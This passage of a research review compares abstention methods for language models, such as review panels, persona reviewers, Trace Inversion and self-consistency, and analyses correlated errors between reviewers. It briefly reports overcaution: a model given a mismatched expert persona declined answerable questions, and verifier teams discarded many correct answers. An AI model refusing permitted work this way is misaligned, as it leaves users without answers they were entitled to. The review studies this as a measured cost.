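(The paper's main table has 0.702 for Trace Inversion on Phi-4 and 0.762 on gpt-oss-120b, but the average of the nine individual scores gives the figures here.)

Among the first five methods, COMPETE came first on three models, including the original Qwen model, and last on the DeepSeek-trained version. COOPERATE came last on the original Qwen model and first on the DeepSeek-trained version, where it beat token probability by only 0.001. The two models are the same size and share an origin, so the reasoning training probably caused the change in ranking. An operator who chose a method based on one model's results could therefore end up with the worst of the five on its successor.

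COOPERATE was especially weak at recognizing when a reading passage lacked the information needed to answer a question. On average, its abstain accuracy was 0.32 lower on QuAIL than on the two answerable sets in the same group, compared with a gap of 0.07 for COMPETE. On gpt-oss-120b, COOPERATE scored 0.812 on HellaSwag and 0.312 on QuAIL. One likely reason is that COOPERATE's reviewers judge whether the proposed answer is correct, and their prompt doesn't tell them to check whether the question has an answer.

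The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before applying the five simpler or older methods, which lowered each method's average score by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Similarly, *AbstentionBench*, a collection of tests with unanswerable questions, found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining by 24% on average. A well-written instruction helped but didn't remove the problem.

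The comparison is limited because it includes no repeated-sampling method, although self-consistency was one of the strongest simple methods in 2024. It also doesn't report coverage or the models' ordinary accuracy. For example, COOPERATE's abstain accuracy with gpt-oss-120b on MMLU was 0.749. If the model got more than 75% of those questions right, never abstaining would have scored higher.

### How Trace Inversion works

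Trace Inversion tests which question the model has answered. Gourabathina and colleagues argue that many bad answers come from a model replacing the user's question with a slightly different one, by filling in a missing detail or accepting a false assumption. The method looks for this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model reads only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
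3. Three separate tests compare the reconstructed question with the original, and the system abstains if at least two of them find a mismatch.

One of the three tests uses a small model to turn both questions into vectors, then measures how similar the vectors are. Another prompts the language model to judge whether the two questions have the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, to check whether the original question supports the reconstructed one.

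A BBQ question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber, then asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include the answer. When gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question from its own reasoning, it wrote one about who is "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on age. The two questions' vectors were too similar for the first test to detect the change, but Granite Guardian detected it.

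Among the individual tests, vector similarity did best on the math and knowledge sets, averaging 0.842, probably because an invented detail changes the text a lot. Granite Guardian did best on the sets about bias and misconceptions, and the language model's own comparison did best on comprehension.

Trace Inversion with all three tests beat the other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Two of its three votes come from other models, so it isn't purely a self-check. The version that uses only the language model's own comparison averaged 0.694, compared with 0.732 for the full method and 0.576 for COMPETE. This version also beat all five other methods on each of the four models, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the other models' votes.

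It's less clear why the method works on questions with a definite answer. A model that wrongly believes Bernardo kills Tony in *West Side Story* could write reasoning from which anyone could recover the exact question. The recovered question would match the original, so the method would miss the wrong answer. Yet the method scored 0.885 on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. Perhaps a model that lacks the relevant knowledge often drifts away from the question as it reasons. Some of the score may also reflect how many questions the model got right, which the paper doesn't report. Trace Inversion did worse on Knowledge Crosswords, where it scored 0.585 with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.704 for COOPERATE.

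### Single models and agent teams on images and documents

A review step can also have a model check whether the evidence it is given supports an answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-32B-VL. They used 2,079 questions, including exam questions with images and questions about long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image, removing a page or adding a contradictory caption.

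In the simplest setup, one model answered alone. In the team setup, one copy of the model proposed an answer and another copy, the verifier, either approved it or replaced it with "I don't know". This resembles COOPERATE-self with a single reviewer that is also the judge. The researchers tested each setup with a standard prompt and with a strict prompt that stated consequences for wrong answers.

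Each cell in the table gives the share of answerable questions that the system got right, followed by the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Model and setup | Image questions | Document questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3%, 4.9% | 62.9%, 2.0% |
| GPT-5 alone, strict prompt | 61.8%, 37.2% | 61.2%, 53.5% |
| GPT-5 team | 53.6%, 61.7% | 55.8%, 69.4% |
| GPT-5 team, strict prompt | 57.1%, 64.0% | 57.3%, 74.5% |
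| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7%, 1.2% | 67.3%, 17.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 alone, strict prompt | 59.7%, 41.7% | 64.6%, 71.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 team | 38.2%, 82.9% | 46.2%, 85.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 team, strict prompt | 36.3%, 90.1% | 45.4%, 94.3% |

Both models almost always answered under the standard prompt, and switching to the strict prompt achieved much of what the teams did. On the document questions, replacing Sonnet 4.5 under the strict prompt with a team under the standard prompt prevented about 96 answers to unanswerable questions but lost about 154 correct answers, based on the shares in the table. The trade-off was better for GPT-5 on image questions. Under the strict prompt, the team abstained on 27 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-5 alone and lost only 5 points of accuracy on the answerable ones.

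For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, letting the copies exchange feedback for up to three rounds didn't produce better overall decisions than a single pass. For Qwen, both kinds of team did worse than the model alone. When Madhusudhan and colleagues removed the verifier, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell back below 10%, so the verifier caused nearly all of the extra caution.

Self-consistency did poorly here. The researchers sampled Sonnet 4.5 ten times per question and abstained if no answer had a majority. They scored decisions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Self-consistency scored 0.083 on documents and −0.109 on images, compared with 0.284 and 0.334 for a single prompt that told the model to consider whether the evidence was sufficient before answering. A model may fill in a masked part of a diagram the same way every time. Repeated sampling is a necessary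 baseline, but it isn't always a strong one.

The models abstained much more often when the gap in the evidence was obvious. In its most balanced setup, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence was missing and 37.6% of those with a contradiction. These results concern missing or damaged evidence, so they may not apply to questions where the model has a fact wrong.

A trained check can discard far fewer correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) fits a small classifier and a threshold to each model, under the constraint that they discard no answers the model already gets right. On new questions, this method discarded two correct answers with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and four with InternVL3-8B. But unlike COOPERATE and COMPETE, it requires examples with known answers.

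### Newer models still don't abstain reliably

The newest model in these tests of COOPERATE and COMPETE is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Research on later models has mostly measured whether they abstain without a separate check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained two versions of a task, one in which the model should act and one in which it should abstain.

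All 17 models passed 36% of the tasks that called for action, but only 9% of those that called for restraint. In 16 pairs of tasks, at least 16 models completed the action version and at most one held back in the restraint version. For 15 of the 17 models, success on one version went with slightly lower success on the other (average correlation −0.10). Being better at completing a task therefore didn't make a model better at recognizing when not to. A separate check may still be useful for newer models, but these results don't show that reviews or challenges would be the right one.

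### Cost and what a fair comparison requires

The number of model calls per question varies a lot between methods. These counts include the call that produces the proposed answer.

| Method | Calls per question |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 2 |
| Team with one verifier | 2 |
| Trace Inversion | 3, plus two smaller models |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 6 |
| COMPETE, three alternatives, multiple choice | 7 |
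| COOPERATE-self | 8 |

Feng and colleagues list COMPETE as two calls plus the calls to other models, but that count appears to cover only one alternative, and their default is three. They also argue that a few 7-billion-parameter reviewers add little computation when the main model is very large. This doesn't apply to COOPERATE-self, in which all eight calls go to the large model.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of how much computation a method uses. A COOPERATE-self call may produce a paragraph of background, while a self-consistency sample may contain a long chain of reasoning or a single letter. A fair test would give each method the same number of tokens. It would also report waiting time, because self-consistency can draw all its samples at once, whereas COOPERATE-self has to generate the background, then the reviews, then the verdict.

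Every method should also judge the same proposed answers. Otherwise, a method can look better at abstaining just because its prompt led to better answers. The comparison should include a system that never abstains, since it needs no extra computation and had higher abstain accuracy than COMPETE with GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

The comparison then needs to hold coverage equal. For example, if each method answers the 60% of questions with its highest reliability scores, the one with the highest reliable accuracy is the best at that level. Repeating this at several levels shows whether the order changes. Matching coverage requires no known answers, only a count of the questions each method answers and a score with enough distinct values. With five samples, the share that agree on the most common answer can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so self-consistency may be unable to match COMPETE's 34% coverage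 without more samples or a way to break ties. COOPERATE-self and COMPETE can produce graded scores from token probabilities, but the main results in 2024 and 2026 used only their yes-or-no decisions.

The test should also cover several wordings of each prompt. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt that kept its meaning considerably changed which knowledge gaps a method detected in a model. With GPT-3.5 on 1,000 MMLU questions, self-consistency and COOPERATE-self differed by only 1.7 points in abstain accuracy. COOPERATE-self's scores changed by more than that when Feng and colleagues reworded its prompts for Mistral-7B.

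## Whether experts from one model give independent evidence

Three reviews of an answer are more useful than one only if the reviewers make different mistakes. In COOPERATE-self, the same model writes all three reviews, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of correlated reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each judge an answer correctly 70% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always give the same verdict, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

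Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the reviewers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The effective number of reviewers in a panel of n is then roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Averaging n independent verdicts divides their variance by n, but if the verdicts have correlation r, the result is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. With three reviewers and r = 0.8, the effective number of reviewers is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. Adding reviewers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25.

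The panel's accuracy depends on how the reviewers' errors overlap, so the formula alone doesn't give it. One simple way to get r = 0.8 is for all three reviewers to share a single verdict 80% of the time and judge independently otherwise. The majority is then right 71.7% of the time. All three are wrong in 24.5% of cases, compared with 2.7% if they are independent. This matters a lot for abstention, because the judge step gets no warning when all three approve a wrong answer.

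Reviewers need to be accurate as well as uncorrelated. A reviewer that flips a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, but if it joins two independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Greater independence can also make up for lower accuracy. Three independent reviewers who are each right 65% of the time do about as well as the three correlated ones above.

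### Whether an expert role makes a model more accurate

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. They gave six OpenAI and Google models the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in the question's subject or in another field. Others described it as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The models answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

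On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when its expertise matched the subject. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). With dozens of comparisons, this gain could plausibly be due to chance. All three low-knowledge personas made o4-mini less accurate.

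On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, got no significant benefit from any expert persona, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. All five expert personas helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8).

When given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A persona doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, so a system that treated these refusals as warnings would withhold answers that the model could have got right.

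Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas reduced accuracy on factual questions, with MMLU scores falling from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the outcomes when given a math expert persona. Personas helped with tone and format, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens the behavior models learn from instruction training but somewhat weakens factual recall.

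They also tested models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved these models' performance on reasoning, coding and science tasks, whether or not it matched the task. This suggests that the improvement came from the longer prompt rather than the persona's expertise.

A persona can also make text look more expert than it is. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), four judge models scored answers written with and without personas. All four scored the persona answers higher for expert depth and lower for avoiding fabrication, although the size of both effects varied between judges. A judge step might therefore rate an expert persona's review as more convincing even if it is slightly less reliable.

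These studies are only indirect evidence about COOPERATE-self, because its reviewers get a passage of background knowledge and no job title. But they make it doubtful that naming a more suitable expert would by itself improve the reviews.

### What a null result on accuracy leaves open

A persona could help detect errors even if it doesn't change accuracy. Suppose an ordinary prompt and an expert prompt each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, so an accuracy test shows no difference between them. If both give the same wrong answers to the same 30 questions, comparing their answers exposes none of the errors. If the expert prompt's 30 errors all fall on other questions, the two disagree wherever either is wrong. A system that abstained whenever they disagreed would then answer 40 questions, all correctly.

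Basil and colleagues found that personas could dramatically raise or lower accuracy on individual questions. Error detection depends on this kind of variation. But they say that other changes to a prompt have similar effects, so rewording the question might expose just as many errors.

Reviewing an answer is also a different task from producing one. *SLMJury* (2026) tested personas on models that judged whether solutions were correct. A lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's judging accuracy by 10.2%, because the model began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9% when the model was allowed to reason at length, because it began rejecting correct solutions. The best judges hardly changed, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08% across six personas. So a persona may make a weak reviewer more or less willing to object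 without making it better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and may have almost no effect on a strong reviewer.

### How much the errors of different personas overlap

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared changing the persona with changing the model. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labeled the teaching move in 825 tutor remarks, both without a persona and with personas based on the PhD theses of two real experts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 when the persona changed and the model stayed the same, but 0.48 to 0.64 when the model changed and the persona stayed the same.

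Kappa treats agreement on wrong labels the same as agreement on right ones, but other figures in the paper can be used to separate the two for GPT-4o. The model's accuracy was 40.2% with one expert's persona and 41.3% with the other's, and the two versions disagreed on only 110 of the 825 remarks. The published results imply that both versions gave the same wrong label to about 400 remarks. Abstaining whenever they disagreed would have caught less than a fifth of either version's errors.

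The task was hard and its answers were debatable. The two human experts initially disagreed on 336 of the remarks, and a label counts as "wrong" if it differs from the consensus they later reached.

Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, directly measured error correlation on medical cases between pairs of calls with the same persona or with different specialist personas. *More Debate, Same Evidence* measured error correlation among three GPT-5.5 Chat personas that checked whether evidence supported a claim. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a panel of three.

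| Source | Model | Personas | Error correlation | Effective reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coburn and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | Same | 0.690 | 1.26 |
| Coburn and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | Different specialists | 0.648 | 1.31 |
| Coburn and colleagues | Gemma-4 MoE | Same | 0.667 | 1.29 |
| Coburn and colleagues | Gemma-4 MoE | Different specialists | 0.644 | 1.31 |
| *More Debate, Same Evidence* | GPT-5.5 Chat | Skeptic, advocate, domain expert | 0.673 (average) | 1.28 |

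Changing the specialty made very little difference. The confidence intervals for the same persona and for different personas overlap for both of Coburn and colleagues' models, so there may be no real difference.

For GPT-5.5 Chat, the correlation varied between pairs of personas, which the average doesn't show. The advocate, who looked for support, and the domain expert had a correlation of 0.858, so they were nearly redundant. The skeptic and the advocate had a correlation of 0.516, with a range of 0.288 to 0.983 across the six datasets. Opposing instructions may therefore create more variety than different specialties do, although some of that variety could come from the skeptic objecting more often. The personas also debated, which may have made their errors more alike.

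An automatic search for better prompts didn't remove the shared errors. It produced seven alternative sets of instructions for the three personas, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong with the original prompts and with every alternative. The best alternative corrected seven items, but the original panel had abstained on all of them, so the new prompt had mainly made the panel more willing to answer.

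Resampling a model without personas produces similar correlations. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.97 among samples from one model. Most of the correlations between personas fall within that range, although the tasks differ. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), copies of a model received different strategies for competition math problems, such as trying small cases or working backwards. Varying the strategies didn't improve on an ordinary vote either.

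### Where specialist personas do help

Despite these high correlations, Coburn and colleagues found a benefit that resampling didn't reproduce. Their system generates five simulated medical specialists for each case. The specialists propose diagnoses separately, challenge each other's proposals and vote on a final list. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on 570 cases. Recall is the share of reference diagnoses that appear on the list, and precision is the share of listed diagnoses that are correct.

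| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary call | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| Vote over 35 samples | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| One specialist, full procedure | 47.6% | 58.0% |
| Five specialists, full procedure | 60.7% | 50.9% |

The task probably explains much of the difference from COOPERATE-self. Each case has two to seven reference diagnoses, so a specialist can improve the list by adding one that the others missed. A reviewer who can only support or oppose a single answer has less to contribute. Specialists may therefore be more useful for suggesting alternatives, such as those COMPETE picks at random, than for voting on whether an answer is correct.

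The improvement was largest on the cases where one ordinary call did worst, and precision fell by 8.3 points on the easiest quarter of cases. With several other models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall rose but precision fell overall.

### Reviews from the same model and from other models

COOPERATE-others gets its reviews from different models, so it should always beat COOPERATE-self if independence were all that mattered. Feng and colleagues tested both on MMLU in 2024. The table gives coverage, calculated from the published scores, and then reliable accuracy.

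| Model that answers and judges | COOPERATE-self | COOPERATE-others |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42%, 0.571 | 57%, 0.688 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65%, 0.615 | 68%, 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64%, 0.841 | 65%, 0.780 |

Other models' reviews helped Mistral-7B and Llama 2, but GPT-3.5 did better with its own. In that comparison, GPT-3.5 answered nearly the same share of questions with either kind of review, so answering fewer questions doesn't explain the difference. Its own reviews also gave higher reliable accuracy on Knowledge Crosswords (0.794 against 0.659) and HellaSwag (0.878 against 0.790), although they led it to answer fewer questions on HellaSwag.

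The reviewers' strength is a likely explanation. Without abstaining, GPT-3.5 got about 70% of the MMLU questions right, compared with about 60% for Llama 2 and 50% for Mistral-7B. Either of the other two would therefore be a weaker reviewer for GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B could get help from stronger models. A majority vote of three independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time is right only 64.8% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer who is right 70% of the time.

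Feng and colleagues' explanation that COOPERATE needs a strong model could account for COOPERATE-self's improvement with GPT-3.5. It doesn't explain why other models' reviews were worse, because GPT-3.5 was the judge in both versions. A proper test would vary the reviewers' strength while keeping the answering model and the judge the same.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues came closer to that test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). In their system, two roles propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation from the evidence. Software checks the quotations, and an auditor decides what each one establishes. The system then issues a verdict or abstains.

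In an early trial, one 9-billion-parameter model filled every role. Of the system's 50 verdicts, 22 were wrong, and a single call to the same model had also got all 22 of those claims wrong.

The main experiment used 300 claims and gave every role the same prepared evidence. With Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, 79% of the verdicts were correct. When Gemma 4 31B, a model from another company, replaced Qwen as the auditor only, 77% were correct. The system issued more verdicts with the new auditor, and its overall accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but this gain was within the margin of error (interval from −1.3 to 6.7). The new auditor also did not make the system's errors more independent of those of a single Qwen judge.

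This is consistent with the gains that Mistral-7B and Llama 2 made from outside reviewers. Those reviewers answered from memory and could supply facts that the first model lacked, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues' auditor read the same passages as the other agents. A different model may help more when the first model lacks knowledge than when it misreads evidence that both have.

### Errors that different models share

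Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
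| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The random figures assume that every wrong option is equally plausible, which is rarely true, so some of the agreement must come from questions with one especially plausible wrong option. But models from the same company agreed more than others did, as did models with the same architecture, which suggests that shared origins also contribute. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. A stronger reviewer knows more, but it may be more likely to share the answering model's remaining mistakes.

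Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. A reviewer in COOPERATE-others can approve a wrong answer for the same reason.

Kohli measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, three models would be equivalent to 1.68 independent ones, more than the roughly 1.3 for three personas of one model, although the two figures come from different tasks.

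All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and the shared answer was wrong in 9.1% of them. Independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different errors, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any two models (a correlation of 0.603). The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included pairs that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

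Mixing models can still help with uncertainty estimates. *CoE* introduces Collaborative Entropy, which adds the semantic entropy within each model to a measure of how far the models' answers differ from the group average. On two sets of factual questions, Collaborative Entropy estimated uncertainty better than standard measures, and its advantage grew as the researchers added different models. The experiments used three small models, so they don't show how much a strong model would gain.

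Evidence that mixing models improves accuracy is weaker. In *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026), a group of different models scored 72.4% on 500 questions about images, while three personas of a single model scored between 64.8% and 70.2%, depending on the model. The mixed group beat the best single-model group by only 2.2 points, which could be chance with 500 questions.

How similarly models perform also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) correlated the scores of pairs of models over repeated runs of open-ended optimization problems. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning problem and −0.45 to −0.20 on a molecule-design problem, where one model tended to do well on runs where the other did badly.

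## Wrong answers that the model repeats under every check

On some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so comparing its answers reveals no disagreement and no reason to abstain. These questions matter most for abstention, but an average correlation between reviewers does not show which ones they are.

### Errors that survive 15 samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

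The definition of a self-consistent error is less strict than it sounds, because a low temperature makes repetition more likely. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates that differ by one token, and it gives the wrong one 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 this rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, and there is about a 40% chance that all 15 samples repeat the error. For some self-consistent errors, the model would therefore give other answers at a higher temperature.

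Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. So as models grew, resampling could expose a smaller share of their remaining errors.

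The researchers then tested how well different scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. One score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.8192 | 0.6325 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.7625 | 0.6251 |
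| Semantic entropy | 0.8820 | 0.4608 |
| Probe | 0.9249 | 0.7917 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.9408 | 0.8659 |

On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy was the best of the three scores that need no training, but it fell below chance on self-consistent ones. The below-chance result follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, such an error can at best tie with a correct answer. If a share x of the correct answers also has an entropy of 0, the AUROC is x/2, which is at most 0.5.

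Asking the model whether its answer is true is the closest of these methods to an expert review. Across four models and two question sets, this method's AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and it beat semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons. It detected self-consistent errors less accurately than inconsistent ones, but a model's reply can evidently indicate some uncertainty about an answer that it always gives.

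### Adding a second model's activations

The last row of the table shows the cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. A second probe then uses the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score is (1 − λ) times the first probe's score plus λ times the second's. Tan and colleagues chose λ using separate questions with known answers.

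The method relies on different models having different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, given another wrong answer, or repeated Qwen's in only some samples. The figure covers just one pair of models, and Llama was five times the size of Qwen.

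Kim and colleagues report a much higher figure, 60%, for models on the Helm leaderboard, but they counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right.

Much of the benefit may come from the verifier's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 if it was another Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. With verifiers of about 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Switching from Qwen to Llama added about 0.01, while using a much larger verifier added more than 0.03. With the largest Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, so the final score did not use the first model's activations.

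The cross-model probe needs labeled answers and access to the verifier's activations. Companies generally don't provide that access for models they offer only as an online service. An operator without it could still ask a second model to review the answer, as COOPERATE-others does, but this experiment didn't test that.

### How often high agreement is wrong

Requiring all 15 samples to match is an extreme case. Operators usually set a lower threshold, and two audits from 2026 show how many errors can pass it.

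Ding's audit found that gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong 48% of the time. It produced 12 sets of results from three gpt-4.1 models on two question sets. In all 12, questions with higher agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, but the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59, and it was lowest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA. On average, 89% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on the majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, but gpt-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

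Many of these errors persisted when the prompt changed. The samples came from prompts that 53 people on a graduate course wrote themselves. On 28% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, and most samples were wrong for every person who ran the question. Only two or three people ran a typical question, and Ding warns that a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

Some of the agreement depended on where the options appeared. Ding put the options for 48 questions in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. The majority answer had the same content in all the orders on only 56% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. Resampling a multiple-choice question without reordering its options can therefore make a preference for a position look like knowledge.

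In a smaller test with 10 samples per question, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was similarly overconfident. Its samples reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in only 20% of its high-agreement cases, so the strongest model in a family doesn't necessarily give the most trustworthy agreement.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The majority answer was less likely to be right than a single random sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Using the majority answer still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

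Both results can be true because voting picks the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If 30% of samples are right and 60% share one wrong answer, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples almost never is. If the shares are reversed, voting raises the chance of being right from 60% to nearly 100%. Large gains on a few questions can therefore outweigh smaller losses on many others.

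Bahuguna's figures also show what would happen if the system abstained whenever fewer than 75% of samples agreed:

| Model | Accuracy of the majority answer | Coverage after abstaining | Reliable accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 18% | 28.6% |

Agreement helped with Qwen, but nearly half of the answers given were still wrong. It didn't help with Llama. The Llama result is weak evidence about more capable models because it rests on only 35 answers and the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

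Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A system that stopped after eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise drew 64, was about as accurate as one that always drew 64. It used 63% as many samples with Qwen and 71% as many with Llama.

Bahuguna also tried using the model's token probabilities. The average uncertainty over a whole response was almost useless because only one of its about 602 tokens was the answer. Measuring the answer token alone didn't solve the problem. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, its answer letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than any other letter, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the answer. The probability of the final letter is therefore a poor guide to which of several conflicting samples to trust, although it did separate right from wrong answers slightly when Bahuguna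 compared different questions.

The first version of the paper attributed the failures of both agreement and average uncertainty to averaging over the whole response. Bahuguna later withdrew this explanation because it accounts only for the failure of average uncertainty. The paper now treats the failure of agreement as an open problem.

### Why independent samples can agree on a wrong answer

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers arises simply because a model favors one wrong answer to a given question. Such a preference would lead even independent samples to repeat that answer. Samples drawn together could agree more than the preference predicts, for instance if the wording of their shared prompt pushed them all towards one answer.

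Their method needs several batches of samples for each question:

1. Take a batch in which the majority answer is wrong.
2. Use the other batches for that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
3. Simulate batches of independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the ones with a wrong majority.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

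If 80% of samples agree in the real batches and 72% in the simulated ones, the ratio is 0.9, so a stable preference for certain answers would account for 90% of the agreement.

Calculated from Ding's data, the ratio for the gpt-4.1 models was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a set of competition math problems with whole-number answers. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it was 1.00 to 1.06 on both sets. Some ratios are slightly above 1 because the preferences were estimated from limited data.

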